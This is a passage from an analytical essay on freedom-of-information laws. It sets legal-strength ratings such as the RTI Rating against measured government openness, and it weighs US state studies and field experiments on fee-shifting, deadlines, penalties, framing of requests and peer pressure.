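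Adding up the category scores produces some odd rankings. In 2019 the US law ranked 69th of 123, behind those of Russia, Rwanda and Uganda. In the June 2026 table all three are still ahead of it, with Russia 43rd, Uganda 46th and Rwanda 68th. Russia's law has full marks for scope, but the Centre for Law and Democracy's *Russia* calls its exemptions flawed. Officials can withhold a record without showing that its release would do harm or weighing the public interest in releasing it, and the law on state secrets takes precedence. The Rating lets good coverage make up for bad exemptions, but a Russian who asks a security agency for a file gains little from broad coverage if the agency can lawfully refuse.

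### Setting the scores against practice

Afghanistan's FOI law ranks first in the world, with 139 points, but the Centre for Law and Democracy last scored it in January 2020, before the Taliban took power. The World Justice Project, which surveys how law works in people's lives, ranked Afghanistan second from last in its 2025 Rule of Law Index. Denmark came first, although its FOI law ranks only 114th. The index covers much more than openness, but the World Justice Project has also made narrower comparisons.

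In *Legal Rights on the Books and in Practice*, Botero, who then directed the World Justice Project, plotted RTI scores against the open government scores in the 2014 edition of the same index and found a negative correlation. Austria and Germany had some of the weakest laws but very open governments, while Liberia, El Salvador and Sierra Leone had strong laws and below-average openness. In 2015 the World Justice Project repeated the exercise with a new Open Government Index of 102 countries, at least 73 of which had FOI laws. It found no relationship and concluded that such laws "do not suffice" to guarantee the right to information.

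The new index described by Botero and Ponce (2015) has four parts: published laws and government data, the right to information, civic participation, and complaint mechanisms. A government can therefore score well by consulting its citizens and handling complaints properly, even if it answers FOI requests badly. More than 100,000 members of the public answered the survey behind the index, as did experts in each country.

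The choice of measure can reverse a country's position. Germany is Botero's leading example of a weak law with open practice. But Berliner's *Institutionalizing Transparency* (2012), using a measure that covers only information requests, scored Germany 45 out of 100, below the average for countries with FOI laws. By that measure, Germany's practice is mediocre. *Measuring Openness* (2012), a survey of transparency ratings, describes the field as a patchwork in which different ratings cover different countries and parts of government.

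Countries with no FOI law have no RTI score, so both plots also leave them out and can't show whether having a law is better than having none. Berliner compared the two groups and found an average practice score of 54 in countries with an FOI law and 25 in countries without one. The selection problem probably accounts for some of that gap.

### Berliner's two stages

Berliner treats the spread of FOI laws as a two-stage process. A country first passes a law, whose text may be strong or weak, and officials then have to make it part of their routine. Politicians can resist at either stage, so a government may pass a strong law and never carry it out.

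He argues that a ruling party that expects to lose power has a reason to pass an FOI law as insurance, because it will soon want access to its successors' files. In his data on developing and post-communist countries from 1990 to 2008, governments were more likely to pass an FOI law if the opposition was strong and power had often changed hands, and also if other countries in their region had passed one.

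Berliner studied the text using the RTI scores of 75 laws passed between 1966 and 2008. Newer laws were stronger, as were those of democracies and of common-law countries, most of which are former British colonies. Richer countries had weaker laws. Corruption made no clear difference.

Article 19, a campaign group in London, had published critiques of draft laws in 20 of the countries. Among laws passed from 1999 onwards, each additional critique was also associated with a score about 6.5 points higher. Berliner found that Article 19 tended to choose less democratic countries and weak drafts, which is evidence against the possibility that it simply chose countries that were going to pass strong laws anyway. But its critiques and the RTI Rating both draw on international standards, so a government that took its advice would almost automatically score better. If a foreign group can raise a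 law's score by commenting on the draft, a high score is weak evidence that the government wants to be open.

Berliner measured practice with the Global Integrity Report, in which local researchers and journalists answered five questions about each country. They judged whether people got responses, and decisions on appeals, within a reasonable time and at a reasonable cost, and whether officials gave reasons for refusals. These questions measure speed and procedure fairly well but barely measure how informative the released records were. Berliner had scores for 49 countries with FOI laws.

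Countries with stronger legal text did not do better in practice. In a simple comparison, countries whose laws scored ten points higher scored about three points lower on practice. Serbia had the strongest text in the sample and Lithuania the weakest, yet Lithuania did better in practice. South Korea had the best practice and Angola the worst, although their laws were of similar strength. Berliner also tested each of the seven categories and found no positive link with practice for any of them, including sanctions.

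National wealth and democracy predicted practice much better than the strength of the law did. For an otherwise average country, moving from one standard deviation below the average income to one above it raised the expected practice score by 24 points. The same move in democracy raised it by about 12. In poorer countries, practice was also better where more local groups worked on freedom of information. Public criticism by Article 19 after a law passed made no measurable difference.

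Wealth may explain much of the negative link between text and practice. Berliner's estimates imply that a country with an average income of $5,000 will have a law about 13 points weaker than a similar country with an average income of $1,000, but practice about 14 points better. Comparing these two countries would suggest that strong laws make governments more secretive, even if the text had no effect on practice. When Berliner adjusted for income, democracy, corruption and the law's age, the negative link shrank and was no longer statistically significant in his main model, though it remained significant in some other versions. None of the models showed a positive link.

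### Bulgaria

Bulgaria had the second-best practice score in Berliner's data, after South Korea, although it was poorer and had weaker institutions than several of its neighbours. A separate test by the Open Society Justice Initiative, a legal advocacy group, had a similar result. Its researchers sent 1,926 requests to public bodies in 14 countries and published the results in 2006. Bulgarian bodies complied with their law 64% of the time, the highest rate among the 14 countries, and left only 24% of requests unanswered.

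The text of Bulgaria's law, passed in 2000, does not explain this. The law set up no information commission or internal appeal, which is presumably why it has only 3 of the 30 points for appeals. Berliner gives most of the credit to the Access to Information Programme (AIP), a Bulgarian group founded in 1996. AIP trained 200 to 300 civil servants a year, advised people in more than 4,000 cases and took more than 190 of them to court. In 2003, in a case that AIP supported, the Supreme Administrative Court ruled that an agency breaks the law by ignoring a request, although the FOI law had no specific provision on silence.

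Lawyers and judges supplied a rule that the drafters had left out. The text still mattered, because they could do this only under a law that gave people a right they could enforce in court. Bulgaria's law is also weak mainly in one category. It gets full marks for scope and a good score for procedures. Berliner picked the country because it did unexpectedly well, and some of his evidence comes from AIP's own reports. Foreign donors paid for most of AIP's work, and drafters elsewhere can't assume that a similar group will appear.

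### Pozen's objection and the reply

Pozen (2020) argues in *Seeing Transparency More Clearly* that transparency policies have no straightforward relationship to the goals of government, so scholars must study them in the legal, political and cultural settings where officials make and apply them, not in the abstract. If he is right, readers can't tell how open a country is from its FOI law alone, because the law doesn't show how many staff answer requests or whether journalists can safely publish the records they receive.

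The makers of the RTI Rating agree with much of this. The Centre for Law and Democracy says the Rating covers only the legal framework, and has a separate method for assessing implementation. Mendel, who directed the organisation, says the Rating's real value is in showing lawmakers which provisions to improve. Afghanistan's first-place rank doesn't matter for that purpose. The Pakistani province of Khyber Pakhtunkhwa used the Rating in this way to strengthen its draft law.

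This is a good defence of the index, but it doesn't justify treating a law as proof of openness. The US aid agency MCC adds four points to a country's freedom of information score for having enacted an FOI law, even if its government has never answered a request.

Mendel also makes the stronger claim that a strong legal framework is the "backbone" of a good system and that only a small number of countries combine weak laws with very open practice. Berliner's data don't fit this well, because countries that were strong in only one of the two, law or practice, outnumbered those that were strong in both or weak in both. Mendel also suggests that promotional measures, the area where the best laws are furthest ahead, might be associated with better implementation, but Berliner found no such link.

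### Effects that country scores can hide

Serbia and Liberia had strong FOI laws without openness in practice, so a strong text is not sufficient for openness. The comparisons can't show that a particular clause has no effect.

Suppose a fixed deadline raised practice by ten points out of 100 wherever a country adopted it, a large benefit from one sentence of law. The deadline would add only two points to a country's RTI score, while total scores range from 33 to 139 for other reasons. Even after Berliner adjusted for income, democracy and corruption, his predictions of practice were typically off by about 15 points. With 49 countries, the deadline's benefit could easily go undetected. Testing whole categories helps only a little, because the category that contains the deadline has 14 other indicators.

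Some clauses also work only in combination. Liberia passed its law in October 2010 but didn't appoint an information commissioner until May 2012, so requesters couldn't use the law's provisions on appeals to the commissioner before then. Michener (2019), in *Gauging the Impact of Transparency Policies*, warns that researchers often use tools poorly suited to these policies' gradual and indirect effects. Many of the laws in Berliner's sample were less than ten years old when Global Integrity's researchers scored them.

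A better test would compare places that differ in one clause of their FOI laws but are otherwise much more alike than Serbia and Lithuania. The American states come closer to this, because each has its own FOI law but they share a federal constitution and, mostly, a legal tradition.

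## Comparing FOI provisions across US states

The FOI laws of the fifty states and Washington, D.C., differ in their individual provisions. Some give agencies three working days to respond, while others require only a prompt response. Some also require judges to award legal costs to requesters who win, rather than leaving it to their discretion. Researchers can therefore examine how a single provision relates to what requesters received. The selection problem remains because states chose their own laws, but these comparisons provide the most direct evidence on individual provisions.

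### Two ways of measuring compliance

Cuillier (2019), in *Bigger Stick, Better Compliance?*, studied 7,125 requests that people made to state (not federal or local) agencies for their own purposes from 2014 to 2017. The requests were sent through MuckRock, a non-profit website whose staff help users write and send requests, chase replies and record outcomes. Agencies completed 42% of the requests, with rates from 10% in Alabama to 67% in Idaho and Washington State. The average request took 59 days.

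He counted a request as successful only if MuckRock had marked it complete. The 84 partly completed requests and the 729 that users withdrew therefore count as failures, as do refusals that the law allowed. The mix of requests also varied by state. About 40% of MuckRock's users are journalists, who often want records that agencies would rather keep, so a state could score badly because people asked it harder questions. Completion also fell from 51% in 2014 to 37% in 2017, more than twice the gap Cuillier found between states with and without mandatory fee-shifting. (Part of the fall may be an artefact, because the data end in July 2018 and the later requests had less time to finish.)

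Wagner (2021), in *Inherent Frictions and Deliberate Frustrations*, ran a field audit of 334 counties in nine states. Wagner's team sent 1,002 requests in 2019, and most counties received the same three: two days of sheriff's incident reports, complaints about potholes, and recent collective bargaining agreements. None of these records was secret or legally disputed, so the audit tested whether counties would fulfill easy requests. Counties supplied the records, or pointed to them online, in 63% of cases and replied that they had none in 34%. They refused or did not reply in only 3%. The average request took 17 days.

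The two studies overlap in nine states:

| State | State agencies, 2014–17: requests completed (Cuillier) | Counties, 2019: records supplied (Wagner) | Counties, 2019: "no records" replies (Wagner) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington | 67% | 92% | 9% |
| Iowa | 54% | 65% | 35% |
| Wyoming | 46% | 45% | 51% |
| Wisconsin | 44% | 81% | 19% |
| Florida | 39% | 70% | 30% |
| Maine | 38% | 73% | 21% |
| Oklahoma | 31% | 23% | 68% |
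| New Jersey | 25% | 73% | 27% |
| Mississippi | 22% | 37% | 55% |

Washington leads in both studies, and Oklahoma and Mississippi do badly in both. But New Jersey, under the same statute, is near the bottom in one and tied for third in the other. Results can evidently depend a great deal on who receives the request and what it asks for.

The "no records" replies make Wagner's results hard to interpret. A rural county may have had no complaints about potholes, and a county without unionized staff has no bargaining agreement to send. Such counties are probably more common in some states than in others. Agencies can also use the reply to get rid of a request. In another audit, Selin and Butcher's *How Free Is Information?* (2024), an Arkansas agency replied that it had no matching records, but the researchers then found them on a public website.

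### Fee-shifting

Suing an agency may cost a requester more than the record is worth. With fee-shifting, a lawyer may take the case without charging the requester and collect fees from the agency after winning. In the decision rule, this raises both the chance that a refusal has consequences and their size, so there is good reason to expect fee-shifting to work.

Cuillier found that agencies completed 45% of requests in the 21 jurisdictions where judges must award costs, and 39% in the 30 where judges may choose to or the law is silent. The correlation was .30, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. If mandatory cost awards made no difference, a correlation that strong would occur about 3% of the time. The only other legal provision with a statistically significant link to completion was a rule that requesters must live in the state. The six states with this rule completed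 fewer requests (a correlation of −.35), but the link faded once he also accounted for region.

The link with fee-shifting also weakened when he adjusted for other differences between states. His regression included ten factors, among them income, education, religion, political ideology and region. Mandatory fee-shifting was associated with a completion rate 4 points higher, but the margin of error ranged from about 2 points lower to 10 points higher. Region had the largest estimate. Agencies in eight central southern states, from Texas to Kentucky, completed only 28% of requests, compared with 44% elsewhere. The adjusted gap was still almost 10 points, but even that gap narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

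In his abstract, Cuillier attributes the regional pattern to political culture. He used a 1966 classification in which a state is "traditionalistic" if people there tend to see government as a guardian of the status quo and politics as a privilege of the qualified. Traditionalistic states completed fewer requests, but the estimate for culture was close to zero once the regression included region. The two measures overlap heavily, and 51 cases are too few to separate their effects. Nobody has yet identified why Southern states differ from the rest.

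Cuillier also correlated completion with nine measures of law and transparency. If none of them were related to completion, the chance of at least one "significant" result would still be about 37%, assuming the tests were independent.

The number of states with mandatory fee-shifting is uncertain. Sanders and Stewart (2021) write in *Ghosted by Government* that only a handful have it, and name Florida and Illinois. Illinois came 11th in Cuillier's ranking and Florida came 31st. Florida has a reputation as one of the most open states, and its rank surprised many of the experts he consulted.

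Advocates are more confident than these figures justify. NFOIC, a national coalition of open-government groups, calls stronger fee-shifting "paramount" to ensuring compliance, and Cuillier suggests that campaigners focus their lobbying on it. Fee-shifting has the strongest case of any clause in these studies, with a plausible mechanism and some supporting data, but the data show only a 6-point gap that shrinks and becomes uncertain after adjustment.

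### Penalties

Cuillier ranked each state's penalties on a five-point scale from none to jail and found no relationship with the share of requests that agencies completed (a correlation of −.04). Agencies completed 41% of requests both in the 15 states that threaten jail or a fine above $1,000 and in the other states. In Wagner's audit, counties in states with heavier penalties took about 23% longer to finish a request, but this difference could easily be due to chance.

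The likely reason is that hardly anyone is penalized. Wagner describes how Jenna Garland, press secretary to the mayor of Atlanta, told a colleague handling a request for the mayor's unpaid water bills to "be as unhelpful as possible". Her conviction in 2019 was the first under Georgia's Open Records Act, and national newspapers covered it as a rarity. She paid a $1,980 fine. Colorado repealed its own criminal penalty in 2017, and the head of the state's open-government coalition said the group couldn't recall a single prosecution.

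A severe legal penalty seems to achieve little when officials almost never face it, as the decision rule predicts. These studies can't show what would happen if a state enforced such a penalty.

### Deadlines

Deadlines are the clearest case of detail in an FOI law, because a drafter can easily replace "promptly" with a number. Cuillier sorted the states into three groups and compared the average time that requests took:

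| Deadline in the law | Jurisdictions | Average days |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 days | 18 | 51 |
| None, or only "prompt" | 17 | 60 |
| 6 to 30 days | 16 | 63 |

The pattern fits the idea that a short deadline makes officials hurry while a long one lets them wait. But with so few states, differences this large would arise by chance about one time in five. Deadlines also had no relationship with whether agencies completed requests at all (a correlation of .05). Cuillier still lists a short deadline among the provisions that appear to help. Sanders and Stewart cite his work as suggesting a correlation, but later in their article they more carefully call it a difference that needs further study.

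Even the fastest group took 51 days on average under laws that allow at most five. Some of these deadlines cover only the agency's first response, not the delivery of the records, but the gap is still very wide.

The average time to close a request can also mislead, because it includes refusals. Arkansas agencies closed requests in 24 days on average but completed only 16% of them, while Washington agencies took 82 days and completed 67%.

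In Wagner's audit, counties in states with a deadline finished requests about 10% sooner, which could be chance, but they needed about a third fewer reminders. That saves the requester roughly one email or phone call for every four requests. Wagner says the analysis used the number of days in each deadline, but the published averages fit a yes-or-no variable, so the result probably compares having a deadline with having none. Wagner's analysis of whether requests succeeded leaves out both deadlines and penalties, so the audit can't show whether either one helps people get records.

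Researchers don't always agree on which states have a deadline. Sanders and Stewart list Alaska among the states with no time limit, while Selin and Butcher write that its agencies must respond within ten days. Sanders and Stewart also list Iowa, but quote its law as allowing "reasonable" delay of up to twenty days. Colorado requires access within a "reasonable time" but presumes this to mean three working days or less, so its clause contains both a standard and a rule. Reclassifying a few states could easily change a nine-day difference between groups.

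Courts have also been reluctant to punish lateness. Texas gives an agency ten business days to ask the attorney general whether it may withhold a record. Sanders and Stewart describe two cases in which the city of Dallas missed this deadline, by its own account through "inadvertence". In 2017 the state's supreme court still let the city withhold the documents, which were communications with its lawyers, even though the law set an exact deadline.

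### Wagner's strongest predictors

Four features were associated with more success in Wagner's audit: a legislature that is itself subject to the FOI law, an independent advocacy group, an explicit fee schedule, and a strong oversight office. An advocacy group counted only if it was active and worked solely on open government. An oversight office had to be independent of the attorney general and able to investigate and issue binding decisions.

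Wagner reports these results as odds ratios. To illustrate them, the following table uses a hypothetical state that lacks a feature, where half the requests end with records and the other half with a "no records" reply. It shows what Wagner's estimates imply if the state had the feature and was otherwise the same. The last column applies Wagner's separate estimates of speed to the average of 17 days.

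| Feature | Requests that end with records, starting from 50% | Days saved on a 17-day request |
|---|---|---|
| Legislature subject to the law | 89% | 5 |
| Independent advocacy group | 87% | 5 |
| Explicit fee schedule | 77% | 8 |
| Strong oversight office | 63% | No clear difference |

These would be very large effects for single provisions. But the strongest provision, which opens the legislature's own files, can hardly have worked directly, because all the requests went to counties and the provision doesn't change what a sheriff must release. Wagner reads it as a sign that legislators were sincere about transparency and willing to accept some inconvenience for it. This is the selection problem again. A state that copied the clause without that commitment might gain nothing at the county level, although people would gain access to the legislature's records.

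The number of states is a more serious limit. Every county in a state works under the same FOI law, so the 1,002 requests test only nine legal texts. Wagner's analysis of speed has nine adjustable numbers, one for each of eight legal variables plus a constant. With only nine states, such a model can generally match every state's average exactly, whatever the real causes are, just as a straight line can always pass through two points. The state averages therefore can't show whether the explanation is wrong. Wagner also reports no adjustment for requests within a state sharing a law, so the results look more certain than they are.

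The finding on advocacy groups shows how little variation there is. According to Wagner's averages, 81% of the requests went to states with a group, and the other 192 went to states without one. Mississippi received 123 requests and Wyoming 69, which add up to 192, and no other combination of the nine states gives that total. The comparison is therefore apparently between these two states and the other seven. Anything else that sets Mississippi and Wyoming apart, such as small rural offices with few records, could produce the same result. Oklahoma, which had the lowest success rate, must have had a group.

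Still, evidence from Bulgaria makes the finding more believable than the American data alone would. Berliner gave an independent group of this kind most of the credit for the country's good practice. Wagner adds that these groups can respond to new forms of evasion faster than a legislature can. However, a legislature can't create an independent group by writing a clause.

Cuillier's results on oversight offices are weaker than Wagner's. States with an ombudsman, an official who mediates disputes over records, completed 44% of requests, compared with 40% in states without one, a difference that could be due to chance. But Cuillier counted any formal programme, which 39 jurisdictions had, while Wagner counted only offices with real powers. Both results would make sense if mediators who can only advise do little and offices that can give orders do somewhat more, but neither study tested that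 directly.

### Where the studies disagree: fee schedules

Some states let agencies charge "reasonable" or "actual" costs, while others fix a price, such as 25 cents a page. Wagner scored a state 0 if its law gave no guidance on fees, 1 for ambiguous wording and 2 for a specific schedule. The published averages imply that none of the nine states scored 0. The audit therefore compared an ambiguous standard for fees with a specific rule, which is very close to testing whether detail helps. The counties with the rule did better on both success and speed.

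Wagner argues that vague wording lets an office demand an absurd sum and invite the requester to sue if they object. If so, requesters should pay less in states with fixed prices. Cuillier tested this with the same three-way classification across 51 jurisdictions and found no relationship between the type of fee clause and the fees agencies charged (a correlation of .08).

The two results can both be true, since Cuillier measured price and Wagner measured success and speed. A fee clause could also help without changing the average price. With a price list, an official can process a request without asking a lawyer what is reasonable. A huge quote could also drive a requester away before any payment, so it might never be recorded as a fee. Cuillier's measure is also rather weak, because agencies charged a fee for only 551 of the 7,125 requests and a few large bills can dominate a state's average.

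But Wagner also suggests that a fee schedule reflects years of legislative effort to improve the law. If so, the schedule may be another sign that a state takes FOI seriously. Wagner's result also conflicts with the finding from Cuillier's larger sample, so it is weak evidence that exact wording helps.

### Counting exemptions

The number of exemptions in a state's FOI statute made no difference to whether requests succeeded in Wagner's audit. This isn't surprising, because Wagner chose records that no exemption covered. A long list of exemptions could still block many requests for more sensitive records.

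More exemptions did go with slower completion. The coefficient is .008 per exemption on a logarithmic scale, which means that each extra exemption goes with about 0.8% more time. On the average of 17 days, that is a little over three hours. Ten extra exemptions would go with about 1.4 more days.

Wagner's coefficient implies a large effect over the full range of exemptions, but it fits the observed times poorly. Wisconsin's statute has 8 exemptions, and its counties took 14 days on average. By Wagner's coefficient, a state with the same law but Iowa's 73 exemptions should take between 23 and 24 days, yet Iowa's counties took 16. Within the model, Iowa's other provisions can account for the difference, but nine states are too few to check whether they do.

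A count of exemptions may also measure little more than drafting style. Wagner counted only those in the FOI statute itself, and the experts who reviewed the figures pointed out that many states have hundreds more in other laws. Tennessee's law had 2 exemptions in 1957 and 538 by 2018, but Selin and Butcher report that what agencies could withhold stayed largely the same, because legislators had mostly replaced broad wording with precise wording.

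### One request to 248 agencies

Selin and Butcher avoided the main weakness of Cuillier's data by sending the same request to agencies in all fifty states. In January 2019 they mailed five departments in each state, covering agriculture, budget, commerce, education and health, to ask for the names, titles and email addresses of staff in certain roles. Of 248 agencies, 45% sent everything, 9% sent part and 20% refused. Most of the rest either never gave a proper answer or wanted more than the $50 the researchers had offered to pay, including Michigan's licensing department, which asked for $830.08.

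Agencies under the same law behaved very differently. Washington's departments were among the quickest in the country, except for its budget office, which never acknowledged the letter. Virginia is allowed to give access only to its own citizens, and a health department official there refused because the researcher lived in another state. Four days later, a more junior colleague sent the records anyway.

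Selin and Butcher measured each state's law with an index that runs from 1 to 11 and is based mainly on fees, penalties, legal costs and response times. They write that a state's score had little connection with how its agencies responded. Cuillier had earlier found almost no correlation (.09) between completion and a different set of ratings, from 2008. Both findings resemble the comparisons between countries, in which stronger legal text didn't go with better practice.

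The statistical models in Selin and Butcher's appendix give more support to the view that stronger laws increase disclosure. After adjusting for other factors, they found that agencies in states with higher scores were more likely to reply and more likely to send everything. The estimated rate of full disclosure rises from roughly 38% in a state with a fairly weak law (one standard deviation below the average score) to 52% in a state with a fairly strong one (one standard deviation above). The link between a state's score and whether its agencies sent at least some of the information was weaker and could be due to chance.

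That is a meaningful difference, but its statistical significance is doubtful. Selin and Butcher grouped agencies by type when they calculated the margins of error, which gave them only five groups, too few for the method to be reliable. Grouping by state would also have made more sense, since the law varies by state. They conclude that the stringency of the law only partly explains disclosure, which is a fair summary of their mixed results.

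The audit puts more weight on who runs the agency. Departments with an elected head were more likely to respond and to send the information than those whose head depends on the governor for the job. But 26 of the 28 elected heads ran agriculture or education departments. Education departments may already keep staff lists on hand for parents and school districts, so the audit can't easily separate the effect of elections from the effect of what the department does.

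States that train their officials in FOI law were less likely to send everything requested. Selin and Butcher suggest that training may make officials more nervous about the law's complexity. Alternatively, states may have introduced training because their agencies were already doing badly.

### A harder set of requests

The Brechner Freedom of Information Project designed its "Dark Desert" audit to test access to more sensitive records. Between November 2023 and January 2024, a student sent the same seven requests to state agencies in each of 44 states, 308 in all. He asked for, among other things, lists of teachers and doctors who had lost their licences, prisoners who had died in custody, and disciplinary complaints against police officers. Agencies had 45 days to reply.

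The project scored each reply on an eight-point scale. A demand for a fee gets 3, a "no records" reply gets 4, a refusal that the researcher confirmed as lawful gets 5, and partial release gets 6. This improves on a simple tally of completed requests, where a lawful refusal and a broken promise count as the same failure. Some of the ranking is debatable, though. An agency that ignores the letter gets 2, a higher score than an agency gets for replying without sending anything.

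The audit tested whether states with more newspapers and richer press associations have more open agencies. It did not compare legal provisions, so it provides no evidence for or against any of them. It also left out six states that require requesters to be residents, including Alabama, Arkansas, Kentucky and Tennessee. Those four are half of the southern group in which Cuillier found the lowest completion rates. But another team could use the same requests and scale to compare deadlines or fee-shifting, with far less noise than in the MuckRock data and far more states than in Wagner's audit.

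### The evidence by provision

The last column of the table gives the confidence these studies justify that adding the provision would itself make agencies more open.

| Provision | Cuillier (50 states and D.C.) | Wagner (nine states) | Selin and Butcher (50 states) | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory fee-shifting | 45% completed, against 39%; uncertain after adjustment | Not tested | Part of an overall score | Low to moderate |
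| Heavier penalties | No link with completion | No clear link with speed; success not reported | Part of an overall score | Very low unless the state enforces them |
| Exact deadline | 51 days for short deadlines, 60 for none, 63 for long ones; may be chance | Fewer reminders, no clear gain in speed; success not reported | Part of an overall score | Low |
| Explicit fee schedule | No link with fees charged | More success and faster replies | Part of an overall score | Low, because the results conflict |
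| Fewer exemptions | Not tested | No link with success; 0.14 of a day faster for each one fewer | Not tested | Very low for routine records; unknown for sensitive ones |
| Oversight office | 44% completed, against 40%, for any ombudsman; may be chance | More success with a strong, independent office | Not tested | Low |
| Independent advocacy group (not a legal clause) | Not tested | More success and faster replies | Not tested | Low to moderate, with support from Bulgaria |
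| Legislature subject to the law | Not tested | Strongest link with success | Not tested | Very low as a cause of openness elsewhere in government |
| Greater legal strength overall | No link with completion | Not tested | Little link in simple comparisons; some after adjustment | Low |

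## Experiments and audits that hold the law constant

Researchers can avoid the selection problem by varying the request instead of the law. They send requests to many public bodies under the same statute, randomly choosing which version each body receives, and compare the responses. The law can't explain a difference between the groups because it is the same for all of them. Wealth, staffing and local attitudes could explain it only if the groups happened to differ in those respects by chance, and with several thousand bodies such differences are small.

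These experiments show what makes officials act on a duty already in the law. Cuillier asked a broader question when he correlated state provisions with compliance.

### Naming the law

In *Transparency at the Parish Pump*, Worthy, John and Vannoni tested whether officials respond better to a formal freedom of information (FOI) request than to an informal one. They wrote to parish councils, the lowest tier of elected local government in England. Most parish clerks work part-time, and none of the councils sampled in earlier research had ever received an FOI request.

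In June 2015 the researchers emailed 4,312 councils to ask for an organisation chart, which could be as simple as a list of councillors and their roles. They labelled half the emails as FOI requests and stated in the other half that "this is not an FOI". Councils that shared a clerk all got the same version.

| Response within two months | Informal request (2,160 councils) | FOI request (2,152 councils) |
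|---|---|---|
| Replied in any way | 9.2% | 20.4% |
| Sent the chart | 3.1% | 9.4% |
| Sent the chart and also made it public | 0.3% | 1.6% |

The FOI label more than doubled the share of councils that replied and tripled the share that sent the chart. With so many councils, differences this large are very unlikely to be due to chance. The label had about the same effect on councils that already published a lot as on those that didn't.

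Worthy and his co-authors emphasize the last row, which shows how many councils published the chart. The emails asked them to do this, although the law didn't require it, and the paper concludes that FOI requests are especially good at getting councils to go beyond their legal duty. But the row amounts to about 34 councils against 7, and it includes some whose chart was already public. The evidence that the FOI label makes a reply more likely is much stronger than the evidence that it changes a council's attitude to openness.

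The legal duty may have been much the same in both groups. Under the UK's FOI Act, a request counts even if it doesn't mention the law, which is why the researchers added the disclaimer to the informal emails. A clerk who read the disclaimer could reasonably think that no duty applied, so it may account for some of the gap. A repeat of the experiment with Dutch municipalities left out the disclaimer, and 89% still answered the formal request, compared with 65% for the informal one. Dutch officials, too, can treat any request for information as an FOI request. Naming the law therefore seems to have a large effect even when it adds little or nothing to officials' legal duties.

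Moral appeals seem to have less effect than invoking the law. Spáč, Voda and Zagrapan (2018) emailed all 2,928 municipalities in Slovakia for *Does the freedom of information law increase transparency at the local level?* Framing the email as an official FOI request made a response more likely, while a moral appeal made no difference.

The English results also show how little an exact clause may achieve by itself. The FOI Act gives public bodies 20 working days to respond, yet about 80% of the councils that received a formal request hadn't replied after two months. Some of the emails probably went to dead addresses or junk folders, and the researchers sent no reminders, so not all of that silence was a decision to ignore the law. Compliance with a duty that nobody had invoked was also low. Every council must have a publication scheme, a public document listing the information it routinely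 releases, but only 16% had one on their website. (A few may have kept a paper copy in the parish office.)

### Threatening to sue

A requester can go further and mention what may happen if the agency refuses. Cuillier (2010), in *Honey v. vinegar*, tested this in two randomised experiments under Arizona's public records law, comparing a friendly, deferential letter with a threatening one that cited the law repeatedly and ended by hinting at a lawsuit. The Student Press Law Center's *Need public records?* (2010) gives the main figures. The centre, which helps student journalists, has some stake in the result because the threatening letter came from its online template.

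In one experiment, 106 police agencies received requests for seven years of use-of-force reports. Of the agencies sent a friendly letter, 4% produced any documents, compared with 14% of those sent a threatening one. If the two groups were about the same size, that is two agencies compared with seven, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The other experiment, which added a neutral letter, covered requests to 219 school districts for the contracts of their superintendents and head football coaches. The success rate was 51% for the friendly letter, 50% for the neutral one and 74% for the threatening one. Since the friendly letter did about as well as the neutral one, the gap must come from the threat raising the rate rather than friendliness lowering it. The three rates average 58%, the same as the share of districts that replied, so they probably count replies rather than contracts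 received. Cuillier also found that threatening letters brought faster responses and lower copying fees, but that officials were more helpful to people who sent the friendly letter.

The threatening letter both cited the law and hinted at litigation, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Judging by the Dutch results, the citations alone might account for a good part of the gain. Cuillier suggests that agencies pass such letters to their lawyers, who know the agency's duties and the penalties better than a clerk does. In the decision rule, the letter raises p, the chance that withholding has consequences, or at least the agency's estimate of it.

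Such a threat is credible only if the requester can sue. The Arizona result therefore gives some indirect support to clauses that let people sue and recover their costs. It can't show how much these clauses matter, because every agency in the experiment faced the same ones. In an interview for MuckRock's *Requester's Voice*, he recommends pointing out the consequences of breaking the law but warns against threatening a lawsuit unless the requester is prepared to bring one.

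### Knowing what peers have done

North Carolina's public records law is unusually vague. Gajda (2026) writes that it requires agencies to provide copies "as promptly as possible" but sets no time limit for a response and doesn't define a denial. An official in the state may not know whether the law requires them to release a particular record, or when a delay becomes a refusal.

*Transparency by Conformity* (Wallach, ben-Aaron and colleagues, 2017) tested whether a county is more likely to comply with a records request if it knows that other counties have done so. The researchers picked 40 of a state's 100 counties at random and asked them for the email archives of county managers and department heads. After 40 days, only eight had fully complied, according to *Peer pressure produces good policy* (Hood, 2018). The researchers then sent the request to the other 60 counties. In half of the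 letters, they added that a number of counties had already fulfilled the request and named the eight.

Collins, in *How the Pressure to Conform Could Make Governments More Transparent*, reports that 35% of the counties that received the extra passage released emails, compared with 21% of the others. The counties that received it also responded a few days sooner on average. With about 30 counties in each group, the 14-point gap is roughly four counties. By a simple calculation, a gap that wide would arise by chance about one time in four. The effect was stronger in counties that bordered one of the eight, which makes a real influence more plausible than the totals alone do.

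Wallach and colleagues suggest two reasons why the message might work. A county may not want to look worse than its neighbours, and its officials may take the neighbours' decision as a sign that the law favours release, which matters more when the text is vague. If the message works mainly as legal guidance, a more exact statute could give that guidance directly, and news about other counties would add less. The experiment can't separate the two explanations, but repeating it in a state with a fixed deadline and a clear definition of denial would help.

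The message was also selective, because it mentioned the eight counties that had complied but not the 32 that hadn't. A county that knew about those 32 might have felt safe refusing. Officials who look to their peers to interpret a vague law can learn to withhold information as easily as to release it.

Moy (2020), in *Can Social Pressure Foster Responsiveness?*, tested social pressure on a much larger group and got a different result. The experiment randomly assigned about 1,400 city executives from all fifty states to three groups of roughly 470. State laws differed, but random assignment spread the states across the groups. A message about officials' duty to the public had no detectable effect, much like the moral appeal in Slovakia. A message about accountability among peers made mayors 6 to 8 percentage points less likely to respond. This negative effect is a little uncertain, because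 after a correction for testing two messages it would arise by chance about 7% of the time.

The North Carolina peer letter named other counties that had already agreed to release their emails, which may have reassured officials that doing so was lawful and normal. Moy's peer message relied instead on the prospect of being held to account, and mayors who read it in later interviews expected someone to use a report on the responses to put pressure on them. Examples of compliance may therefore work better than the threat of exposure, but the comparison is loose because Moy measured replies and the North Carolina team measured released emails. Moy also checked whether the messages worked differently in states whose law sets a specific deadline and found no clear difference.

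### German requests under different laws

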